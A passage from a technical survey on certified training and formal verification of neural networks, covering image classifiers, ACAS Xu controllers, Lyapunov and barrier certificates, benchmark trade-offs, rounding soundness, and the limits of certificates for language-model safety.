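Intervals can prove almost nothing about the MTL-IBP network, even though its training used them. Müller and colleagues saw the same trend when they reduced λ in SABR. The share of images that intervals could certify fell quickly, while the share that MN-BaB could certify rose at first because the network became more accurate. Below a certain λ, the share certified by MN-BaB also fell, because the network had become too hard to verify even with branch and bound.

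Training the MTL-IBP network took 10 hours, and certifying it took about 75. The choice of complete verifier probably matters less than having one. When Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with a second branch-and-bound program on CIFAR-10 at this radius, one succeeded where the other failed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

MTL-IBP's advantage over interval training depends on the benchmark. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it raised certified accuracy from 19.82% to 27.73% at a radius of 1/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy rose only from 35.28% to 35.41%, though standard accuracy rose from 48.51% to 54.28%. On MNIST, certified accuracy also rose by only about 0.1 points. The best weight for the interval term on CIFAR-10 was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. At the larger radius, training apparently depends so heavily on the interval bound that relaxing it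 adds little certified accuracy.

Part of the progress reported in earlier papers came from weak baselines. The best published result for interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had been 52.85%, and better tuning and code raised it to 55.99%. MTL-IBP improved less, from 63.24% to 64.41%, so its lead shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points. That lead is still far larger than the variation between training runs. Over three runs, interval training averaged 55.32% with a standard deviation of 0.68, and MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% with a standard deviation of 0.37. SABR averaged 63.62%, too close to MTL-IBP to show clearly which is better.

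The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and found 2,350 test images that the verifier could not certify for any of the six networks. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 35 such images. Some images seem to be hard for every current method, perhaps because they lie close to images of another class.

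### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

In June 2026, Melis and colleagues published AD-CERT, which changes the attack's part of the MTL-IBP loss. It starts with a teacher, a network with ordinary adversarial training. A second network with the same architecture, the student, then trains on this loss:

(1 − α) · mismatch with the teacher + α · certified loss from intervals

The mismatch is computed on an image altered by a PGD attack against the student. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's class probabilities for the attacked image and the teacher's for the unaltered one, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The teacher is not used in computing the interval bounds.

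The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 10% to another, the student matches it when its scores for the two classes differ by log 9, or about 2.2. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so training always favours a larger lead. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with intervals. The mismatch between student and teacher is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT also depends on a verifier after training.

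AD-CERT reached 79.21% standard accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 0.67 points higher than MTL-IBP's in CTBench. Some of that difference may come from the verifier, since Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN instead of MN-BaB, and some from random variation between training runs. They report the highest certified accuracy for ReLU networks on all five benchmarks they tested, but most gains were below one point. At 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.84% of images, while SortNet, a specialised architecture that does not use ReLUs, had already reached 40.39%.

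Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. With the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-DIST 59.80%, although CC-DIST had slightly higher standard accuracy. CC-DIST reached 64.60% in its original publication, so the choice of teacher and settings may explain much of this gap.

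Comparing the student with the teacher better shows what certified training gives up for provability. The teacher had a standard accuracy of 88.67% and an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%. The student's standard accuracy was 9.5 points lower and its adversarial accuracy 4.0 points lower. In return, the verifier could prove the student robust on about two thirds of the test images, whereas it had failed on all ten images it tried with the teacher.

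## Certified training for controllers and other whole-region specifications

Certified training for image classifiers bounds the loss on a small box around each training image. At a radius of 2/255, each pixel can vary over about 1.6% of its range. Many other specifications cover a much larger set of inputs. Property φ2 of ACAS Xu, which most of the system's networks violate, applies at every possible angle between the two aircraft. A stability condition for a drone applies to every state from which the drone should recover.

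A single relaxation over such a large set is usually too loose to train on, because its errors grow with the range of each neuron's input. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), interval methods often give bounds that are too wide to prove anything on large domains. Verifiers deal with this by splitting the set into pieces, and training can do the same.

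The small network from the earlier sections, f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5), shows the benefit of splitting the input range. With one interval bound for the whole range from −1 to 1, certified training lowered w from 1 to about 0.18 and made the network less accurate above 0.5. If training first splits the range at 0.5, intervals prove a margin of 0.1 on each half with w = 1, so there is no penalty and w stays at 1. If w starts at 3, training still lowers it, because the bound on the upper half is −0.9 and only reaches zero when w has fallen to 1.2.

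### ART: splitting during training

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *ART*, built this idea into a training method. ART keeps a list of regions that together cover the specification's input set, and repeats these steps:

1. For each region, use a relaxation to compute an upper bound on how badly the network could violate the specification there.
2. If every bound is zero and the error on the training data is low enough, stop.
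3. Otherwise, add the bounds to the ordinary training loss and adjust the weights to lower the total.
4. Split the regions with the largest bounds in half, and return to step 1.

ART splits each region along the input with the largest estimated effect on the bound. It estimates each input's effect by multiplying the bound's gradient with respect to that input by the region's width in that direction.

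Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a network for a car that decides whether to report or ignore a nearby object. Its inputs are the speed v at which the object is approaching and the object's angle θ. It has two hidden neurons:

q₁ = ReLU(v + 0.5θ)

q₂ = ReLU(v − θ)

The score for "report" is q₁ − q₂, and the score for "ignore" is 0.5q₁ + q₂. The specification requires "report" to score higher whenever the object is in front of the car and not moving away, that is, for v from 0 to 5 and θ from 0.5 to 2.5. The untrained network violates this at v = 4 and θ = 1, for example, where "report" scores 1.5 and "ignore" scores 5.25.

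Over the whole region, the interval bounds are 0.25 to 6.25 for q₁ and 0 to 4.5 for q₂. Under these bounds, the score for "report" could be as low as −4.25 and the score for "ignore" as high as 7.625, so "ignore" could lead by up to 11.875. ART's loss is this lead divided by √2, which is the distance from this worst-case pair of scores to the nearest pair of equal scores.

The real lead peaks at 6.375, when v = 5 and θ = 0.5, so almost half of the bound comes from the relaxation. Halving the ranges of both inputs gives four regions with bounds on the lead between 3.125 and 9.125. Halving them again lowers the largest bound to 7.75. Each round of splitting halves the overestimate, from 5.5 to 2.75 to 1.375.

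Splitting alone cannot prove a specification that the network violates, so the weights have to change too. With both splitting and weight updates, the largest bound fell to zero after 11 iterations, when ART had divided the input set into 76 regions. The 76 bounds prove that the trained network meets the specification on the whole set, without a separate verifier.

### ART on the ACAS Xu networks

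Lin and colleagues then applied ART to all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using a linear relaxation called DeepPoly instead of intervals. The original training data are not public, so they sampled inputs evenly and labelled them with the original networks' outputs, using 10,000 points for training and 5,000 for testing. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the original network, so the original scores 100% by definition.

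| Original networks | Splitting during training | Proved safe | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 with violations | Yes | 36 | 96.10% | 90.38% |
| 36 with violations | No | 34 | 94.45% | 87.88% |
| 9 already safe | Yes | 9 | 96.25% | 93.82% |
| 9 already safe | No | 8 | 94.29% | 86.32% |

Splitting made all 45 networks provable and raised their mean accuracy by almost two points, as the small network would suggest. It increased the average training time only slightly, from 58 to 69 seconds per network.

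In a later comparison, Leino and colleagues also list all 45 networks as safe after ART, but report an accuracy loss of nearly 6 percentage points. Their accuracy figures, 94.4% and 94.3%, match ART's results without splitting, which left three networks unproved. With splitting, the average loss was about 4 points. Networks that were already safe lost about as much accuracy as the others, so most of the loss probably did not come from correcting violations. It may have come from making the networks provable, or just from retraining them on 10,000 sampled points.

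Lin and colleagues also tried retraining eight representative networks on counterexamples from a verifier. They stopped after 20 passes through the data because the results were no longer improving. Most of the networks still violated their specifications. However, Boetius and colleagues used retraining of this kind successfully on ACAS Xu.

ART can also stall before its bounds reach zero. On a benchmark for predicting whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, ART proved 481 of 500 local robustness properties, compared with 328 for the original network and 420 for ART without splitting. Its accuracy was 96.83%, down from 99.87% for the original network.

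Leino and colleagues' own method corrects a network's outputs while it is running, so it needs no retraining. It enforced nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties on all the networks without changing their accuracy on the test points, and added 0.26 milliseconds to each decision. It works for rules about the ranking of a network's outputs. Showing that a drone will eventually settle into a hover requires a different kind of proof, because the outcome depends on a long series of decisions.

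### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a system, such as a drone's position, tilt and speed, and chooses an action. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to its target state, for example hovering in place. Simulations can test only some of these starting states, and each can run only for a finite time.

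A Lyapunov function can prove, without simulation, that a system will return to its target. It assigns each state a number, V, which Abate compares to stored energy. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If V falls by at least 10% per step, it drops below a millionth of its starting value within 132 steps.

V has to decrease only in the region that the proof covers, usually all states where V is below some threshold. A system that starts in this region cannot leave it by crossing the threshold, because V never rises there. A verifier therefore only has to check one step from every state in the region. Like the other specifications, this check consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the output.

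The check can be difficult even for a simple system. Suppose the state is a single number x, and the controller moves it 10% closer to zero at each step, so the next state is 0.9x. With V = x², V falls by 19% to 0.81x². Suppose the specification requires V to fall by at least 10%, so its next value must not exceed 0.9x².

For a range from a to b, both positive, interval arithmetic compares the highest possible next value, 0.81b², with the lowest possible limit, 0.9a². The proof succeeds only if b is at most about 1.054 times a. Covering the range from 0.01 to 1 takes 88 pieces, and the negative side takes another 88. No finite number of pieces reaches zero, because each piece closer to zero must be smaller than the one before.

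Verification near the target therefore needs special treatment. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work left out a small rectangle around the target. The paper's own proof shows that the system enters a small region around the target and stays there.

### Training on counterexamples and verifying at the end

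Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. The controller is a small neural network, and V is either another network or a quadratic formula. Both forms of V are zero at the target and positive elsewhere by construction, so training only has to make V decrease over time.

PGD searches a box of states for counterexamples, which are states where V does not fall enough or the next state lies outside the box. Training adds them to a collection and adjusts the controller and the Lyapunov function to correct the violations. The box starts small and is gradually enlarged. Another term in the loss lowers V at chosen states that the region should include, since otherwise training could meet the specification by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

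Earlier methods called a computationally demanding solver to find counterexamples during training. Yang and colleagues run their verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. They make some allowance for verification by including a penalty on the absolute values of the weights in their loss. A similar penalty made Xiao and colleagues' digit classifier much easier to verify.

Yang and colleagues also made the specification easier to meet. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, then certified the largest region of the form "V is below a threshold" that fit inside it. The new specification requires V to fall only where it is below the threshold, and allows the region to extend to the sides of the box. In a two-dimensional version of the system that shrinks by 10% per step, this certifies the whole square instead of only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the square's area.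 The difference can be larger in higher dimensions, since the largest ball that fits in a six-dimensional cube fills only about 8% of it.

This change was essential for a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, that could move only in a vertical plane. PGD kept finding counterexamples throughout training under the old rule, but with the new one Yang and colleagues obtained a controller they could prove stable for a region of the drone's six-dimensional state space.

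They also produced the first verified neural controllers with output feedback, where the controller receives only sensor readings instead of the full state. In the quadrotor test, the readings were distances from a laser scanner. Another network, called an observer, estimates the state from the readings, and the proof has to cover the errors in its estimates as well as the drone's real state. The proof therefore covers eight dimensions, four for the state and four for the errors. Verification took 8.9 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for the controller that received the full state.

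### CT-BaB: training on certified bounds

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute these long verification times to the training method. Correcting individual counterexamples does little to tighten the bounds the verifier later computes, so their method, CT-BaB, trains on those bounds directly.

Like ART, CT-BaB divides the box of states into smaller boxes. For each one, a linear relaxation gives an upper bound on the violation, and training lowers the sum of these bounds. The loss also includes a term, with a weight of only 0.0001, for violations that PGD finds, and a term that keeps the region of attraction from shrinking. After each pass through the boxes, CT-BaB halves every box it has not verified, along whichever dimension gives the lowest loss.

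For the quadrotor with output feedback, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million in two hours of training. An even grid with that many boxes would have only about eight slices in each of the eight dimensions, so it matters that CT-BaB splits only where the bounds are too loose. By the end of training, the bounds verified 94% of the boxes. α,β-CROWN then proved the specification on the rest by splitting them further, examining about 2.7 billion smaller boxes.

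Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with the method by Yang and colleagues on the same systems. Each cell gives Yang and colleagues' result first, then CT-BaB's:

| System | Dimensions | Verification time | Training and verification | Volume of proved region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s / 1.8 s | 8.9 min / 1.7 min | 239 / 505 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s / 3.0 s | 13.1 min / 3.4 min | 18.3 / 20.8 |
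| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s / 5.3 s | 8.8 min / 11.9 min | 6.3 / 12.2 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h / 49 s | 1.24 h / 1.51 h | 3.3 / 54.4 |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h / 0.8 h | 9.02 h / 2.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ / 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

CT-BaB's proved region had 16 times the volume for the quadrotor with full state information and 164 times the volume with output feedback. But volume exaggerates the difference in high dimensions. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. Even this larger region fills about 0.1% of the box of states that Shi and colleagues considered.

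The fall in verification time from 8.9 to 0.8 hours also depends on giving the verifier the boxes from training, so that it need not repeat the splitting. Without them, verification of CT-BaB's controller had not finished after 12 hours. The larger region makes this proof harder, so the two methods' times are not directly comparable. On the other systems, CT-BaB's controllers were faster to verify even without the boxes. For the quadrotor with full state information, verification without them took 144 seconds.

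CT-BaB also took less time to train on the two-dimensional systems, but more on the other three. On each quadrotor, it trained for 1.5 to 2 hours, compared with about 8 minutes for Yang and colleagues' method. With full state information, the extra training time exceeded the time saved on verification, but with output feedback the saving was so much larger that the total time fell by more than two thirds.

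### Results over repeated runs

Li and colleagues ran both methods five times on several systems, using different random seeds. On the quadrotor with full state information, CT-BaB's proved regions were again much larger, with an average volume of 44.5 compared with 2.3 for training on counterexamples. But CT-BaB succeeded in four of the five runs, while training on counterexamples succeeded in all five. On the easier of two path-tracking tasks, training on counterexamples did better on both measures. It succeeded five times with an average volume of 24.1, compared with three times and 15.3 for CT-BaB.

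Li and colleagues also developed a counterexample method that obtains much larger regions. Before looking for counterexamples, it trains on states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and extends the training box to include the paths by which the system reaches its target. On a four-dimensional task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the proved region was about 330 times as large as CT-BaB's. Without this first stage, the method failed to produce a verifiable controller.

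The choice of training states can affect the size of the region more than certified bounds do, so CT-BaB's larger regions don't show a general advantage of certified bounds. Verification times, however, differed greatly. α,β-CROWN took about 21 hours to prove Li and colleagues' pole-balancing controller stable, compared with 2.7 seconds for the one trained with CT-BaB. Some of this difference comes from the larger region of Li and colleagues' controller, and some from their specification, which treats time as continuous and so requires bounds on the derivatives of V.

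Their results also show how quickly proofs become harder with more dimensions. They proved stability for systems with two and four dimensions. For three systems with six dimensions, they relied on PGD finding no counterexamples, although they proved that one of these systems never leaves a certain region. For a quadrotor with 12 dimensions, longer PGD attacks often still found counterexamples after training. The only evidence of its stability was over a million simulated flights, all of which reached the target.

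### Barrier certificates

Some specifications require a system to avoid danger but not to reach any particular state. A barrier certificate can prove this. It is a function B with three properties:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every possible starting state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes B fall.

A system that starts where B is zero or negative cannot reach an unsafe state, because it would have to cross the surface where B is zero, and B decreases there as the system moves. For example, suppose a state x starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and moves towards zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero, and that states at a distance of 1 or more from zero are unsafe. Then B(x) = x² − 0.5 is a barrier certificate, because it is at most −0.25 at the start, is at least 0.5 at unsafe states, and falls at a rate of 1 where it is zero.

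*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to serve as B. The loss has one term for each property, computed from bounds that hold for a whole set of states. When the loss reaches zero, the network is a valid certificate, so the method needs no separate verifier.

The third property is the hardest to bound because the surface where B is zero moves whenever the weights change. At each training step, the method splits the state space, discards every piece where the bounds show B cannot be zero, and bounds B's rate of change on the remaining pieces. Unlike a classifier, the network has no labels to match, so training does not have to trade accuracy for provability.

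The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine dimensions, taking between 0.5 and 19 seconds on average. On one eight-dimensional system, it took 1.0 second, while FOSSIL, a program that alternates between training and verification, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. But FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 benchmarks, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19 seconds.

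The perfect success rate also depended on choosing the network and how finely to split the state space for each benchmark. On the benchmark that took 19 seconds, all runs failed with the simplest network or with too little splitting. With a deeper network and finer splitting, 90% of runs succeeded, but the same settings succeeded in only 30% of runs on a simple linear system.

### Known equations and few dimensions

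All these controller and barrier methods need the equations that describe how the system moves in order to bound its next state or rate of change. They also depend on splitting, which becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the states of neurons instead of on the inputs, but acknowledge that verification may become impossible for systems with too many dimensions. More recent work, such as *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), still leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

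Monotone systems, studied in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026), can avoid both limits. In a monotone system, raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. Some traffic models have this property, since more cars on one road now never mean fewer cars on another road later. Within a box of states, the corner with the highest values leads to the highest next state, so one simulator query there gives an upper bound for the whole box, even if the equations are unknown.

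Alavi and colleagues train barrier certificates that are also monotone, so that checks on a finite number of boxes prove safety for the whole state space. Under certain assumptions about how the method divides the space, the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of dimensions. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 dimensions and an oscillator network with 13,659.

The method requires that raising any value of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Many systems are not monotone because some of their parts inhibit others. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, so the same tools often still apply.

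## What certified training costs and what its certificates leave out

Certified training usually lowers standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the best certified networks classify about 80% to 84% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 91% for a similar network after standard training. Developers can adjust the balance between standard and certified accuracy, for example by changing the weight on the interval bound. Each method can therefore produce a range of networks, but most papers report only one. As a result, a method can look better than other methods only because its developers tuned it more carefully or chose a different balance.

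### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Kaulen and colleagues compared the full ranges. For each of four methods, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings per benchmark. It kept the networks that no other network from the same method beat on both standard and certified accuracy. The table shows one network from each range, chosen for comparison with CTBench, which had tuned every method for certified accuracy alone. CROWN-IBP combines intervals with the tighter CROWN relaxation. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, with the changes from CTBench in brackets:

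| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 69.2% / 56.0% (+1.7 / 0.0) | 51.0% / 35.4% (+2.5 / +0.1) | 32.1% / 21.6% (+5.4 / +1.8) |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% (+8.7 / +3.8) | 52.5% / 34.4% (+4.2 / +1.8) | 30.8% / 22.2% (+2.4 / +0.1) |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% (+2.3 / +0.8) | 56.1% / 34.3% (+3.4 / −1.1) | 42.1% / 27.4% (+11.5 / +6.5) |
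| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% (+1.1 / +0.1) | 54.2% / 35.3% (−0.1 / −0.1) | 39.8% / 30.7% (+3.8 / +2.9) |

Better tuning helped some older methods a great deal. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it cut SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP from 10.3 to 3.8 points of standard accuracy and from 6.5 to 3.5 points of certified accuracy, so much of that lead had come from poor settings for CROWN-IBP. For example, later work had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one, which Kaulen and colleagues found crucial for both CROWN-IBP and interval training.

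At 8/255, the newer methods have barely improved on interval training, which dates from 2018. In the table, MTL-IBP's standard accuracy is about three points higher than interval training's, and its certified accuracy is almost the same. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. At smaller radii, the newer methods are clearly ahead, and SABR and MTL-IBP did better than earlier papers had reported.

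The curves also show how much standard accuracy a developer gives up for a little more certified accuracy. At 2/255, another SABR network had 82.0% standard and 64.1% certified accuracy. The one in the table had 0.3 points more certified accuracy but 1.8 points less standard accuracy.

All these figures are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, chose settings by their results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using separate validation images, the curves were almost always worse. These images came out of the training set, so part of the drop may be due to less training data.

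### Whether the cost is unavoidable

Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from making robustness provable. In CTBench, adversarial training at a perturbation radius of 2/255 lowered standard accuracy only from 91% to 89%, while certified training with MTL-IBP lowered it to 79%. Two theorems are relevant to whether better training could recover this accuracy.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that accurate networks with nearly exact interval bounds exist. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded input set and any error δ above zero, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the set are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

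A trained network is a continuous function. So for any accurate network that is robust by a margin larger than δ, there is another network with almost the same outputs that intervals can prove robust. The two small networks f and g in the discussion of certified training are an example. With w = 1, they compute the same function, but intervals are exact only for g.

The proof divides the function's range of values into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each. On any box, slices well below the function's values are fully on and slices well above them are fully off, so interval analysis evaluates both exactly. Only two slices near the minimum and two near the maximum can be uncertain. Each slice contributes at most δ/2, so the error at either end is at most δ.

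These networks are sums of bumps on a grid. The grid must be fine enough that the function changes very little between neighbouring points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a network built this way for images could be too large to build in practice. Baader and colleagues give no limit on its size and no way to find it by training.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) then proved a result that seems to contradict the first. It considers three inputs on a line, −2, 0 and 2, whose correct outputs are negative, positive and negative. A network can be correct at every input less than 1 away from any of these points. But there is no ReLU network of any size for which interval arithmetic can prove this for every radius below 1.

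The output of such a network must change sign at −1 and at 1, so it is zero at both. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, intervals lose precision between them. Here, the interval bounds for some range strictly inside −1 to 1 already include zero, so the proof fails at some radius below 1.

Both theorems can hold because the first allows a small error. Suppose the target function is 1 − |x|, which has the right sign around all three points. Within a radius r of 0, its minimum is 1 − r. A network from the first theorem has a lower bound of at least 1 − r − δ, which is positive for every r below 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, intervals can prove every radius below 0.99. A smaller δ brings this limit closer to 1, but no single network covers every radius up to 1.

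Mirman and colleagues say their theorem explains the gap between certified and standard accuracy. That seems doubtful, because the benchmarks require proofs at only one fixed radius. Their second theorem applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. For points 2 apart with alternating labels, intervals cannot prove any such network robust at a radius of 0.5 around nine or more points, even though robust ones exist. Deeper networks can avoid this limit, as g does in the small example.

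The theorems therefore do not establish how much accuracy a network of practical size must lose. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training does not produce a network that is both accurate and provable, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

### Timeouts after certified training

Certified training makes proofs much easier, but many still take too long. The 2026 competition included problems from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network and timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. Those timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computing.

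Most of the timeouts occurred at small radii. For the wider of the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, the verifier timed out on 14.33% of images, so a better verifier might raise certified accuracy considerably. At 8/255, the verifier timed out on less than 1.4% of images for each network. One of these networks had 57.19% standard accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy, which a perfect verifier could raise to at most 36.83%. The main problem at the larger radius is that the networks have actual counterexamples.

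Verification also takes a lot of computing time during research. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing the final trade-off curve. They recommend that researchers try to train networks that are quick to verify instead of relying on longer time limits.

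Fast verification matters even more once a classifier is in use, because each robustness proof covers only the region around one image, and every new image needs its own proof. A car cannot wait 1,000 seconds for each camera frame. Interval bounds are fast enough to compute, but almost nothing could be proved with them about the MTL-IBP network in CTBench. A developer who needs proofs during operation may therefore prefer ordinary interval training, despite its lower certified accuracy in the benchmarks.

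### Rounding and random seeds

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round their results, so the order of the calculations can affect the answer. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 gives 0, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000, while 1,000 − 1,000 + 4 gives 4. The order of additions in a neural network can depend on the processor, the software and how many images the computer handles at once.

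In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still miss the output a real computer produces. They also built digit classifiers with 98% accuracy in some computing environments and almost none in others. Every verifier they tested, including MN-BaB and versions of β-CROWN, failed to detect the problem in some of these networks.

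Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive verifiers, so the result matters most when a network comes from an untrusted supplier. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very little and is mainly a concern when the proven margin is close to zero. Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could be sound in practice if the deployed computer always did its arithmetic in the same known order and precision and the verifier matched both exactly, but they do not provide such a verifier.

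Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a specification only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one program's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly in the specified set, and the organisers ran the network with fixed software. A counterexample that relied on a tolerance in the output still earned points but could no longer overturn a proof.

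A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so it doesn't cover a retrained network. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which controls choices such as the starting weights. They stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. At a radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images. The standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points for certified accuracy and only 0.057 for standard accuracy.

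Le and Cao compare this with 11 papers that reported gains of less than 10 points in certified robustness, and argue that such gains are unconvincing. But they used ordinary training, which does not make verification easier. Kaulen and colleagues used certified training and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points over three seeds. Differences between seeds therefore cast doubt on gains of a fraction of a point, but much less on larger ones.

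### Inputs and errors outside the specification

A proof of local robustness at 2/255 covers only changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel. Moving an image sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, a change of 255/255. The image looks the same, but the proof doesn't cover it. Rotating the image slightly causes the same problem.

The specification may also be wrong. The ACAS Xu developers accepted the violations of φ2, so that rule was stricter than they needed. A rule can also be too weak, and a verifier cannot detect either mistake. Local robustness alone is a weak requirement if it requires only that the label stay the same near each input, because a classifier that gives every image the same label satisfies it.

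Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates of this kind may provide "more security theater than actual security", mainly because a certificate shows how far an input is from the nearest change of class but not whether its current class is correct. Suppose inputs lie on a line and the class changes at 6. An attacker changes an input's class by moving it from 0 to 10. The altered input is 4 away from the nearest change, so a verifier can correctly certify it at a radius of 3 even though the attack has succeeded.

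The guarantee still holds for attacks within the specified limit, which is why Wong and Kolter could use their bound to screen new images. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but point out that the answer may be wrong even without an attack. In the example, the attacker moved the input by 10, so the guarantee's practical value depends on whether real attackers stay within the limit.

Part of this problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because the correct labels are known. An image counts towards certified accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly, but a system in use has no correct label to check against. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by revealing which regions they don't need to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

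### The gap between verified networks and language models

The competition includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its specifications allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow small changes to all 150,528 numbers in the image. But parameter count doesn't reliably predict how difficult verification is. The α,β-CROWN team proposed two image classifiers that were transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and kept them to two and three layers because larger ones are hard to verify. These had about 60% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their specifications used a radius of only 1/255.

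Kimi K2, an open-weight large language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The lack of an exact specification for harmful text is an even greater obstacle to certifying such models, so developers rely on repeated attacks and retraining.

Verifiers can already handle small text filters. The competition's safeNLP benchmark has two, one for recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and one for medical questions. A language model called Sentence-BERT first converts each sentence into numbers. A classifier with 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,200 parameters then decides whether the sentence belongs to the category. To write a specification, the researchers generated variations of a sentence with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contains them all in the classifier's 30-dimensional input space.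 The classifier has to accept every point in the box.

The proof covers the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT. Someone could phrase the question so that it falls outside the box, and the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence or to one with a different meaning. Even if the filter met its specification, the chatbot behind it could still give an unsafe answer.

### Guaranteed safe AI

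In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which would extend formal guarantees to much more capable systems. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof might bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

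The main objection is that harm in the real world is hard to specify. Some engineering problems have suitable equations. One competition benchmark uses networks that predict settings for an electricity grid, and its specifications limit how far the predictions may violate known constraints, such as the balance between power entering and leaving each point and the maximum load on each line. No comparable equations determine whether a chatbot's advice will lead someone to hurt themselves. A proof also depends on the world model, so it doesn't cover any way of causing harm that the model omits.

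Supporters respond that the work can begin in narrow domains, that world models can include uncertainty, and that AI systems could help write the models and specifications. These arguments make the proposal more plausible for power grids or aircraft than for general-purpose assistants. People would still have to check that an AI-written specification captured what they wanted.

### Correcting the output

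Some guarantees do not require a verifier to bound the network. The self-correcting networks of Leino and colleagues add a final layer that checks each output against the specification and rearranges the scores if the output breaks a rule. For example, φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated action. If it is, the layer can swap its score with that of the next-worst action, which leaves the recommended turn unchanged.

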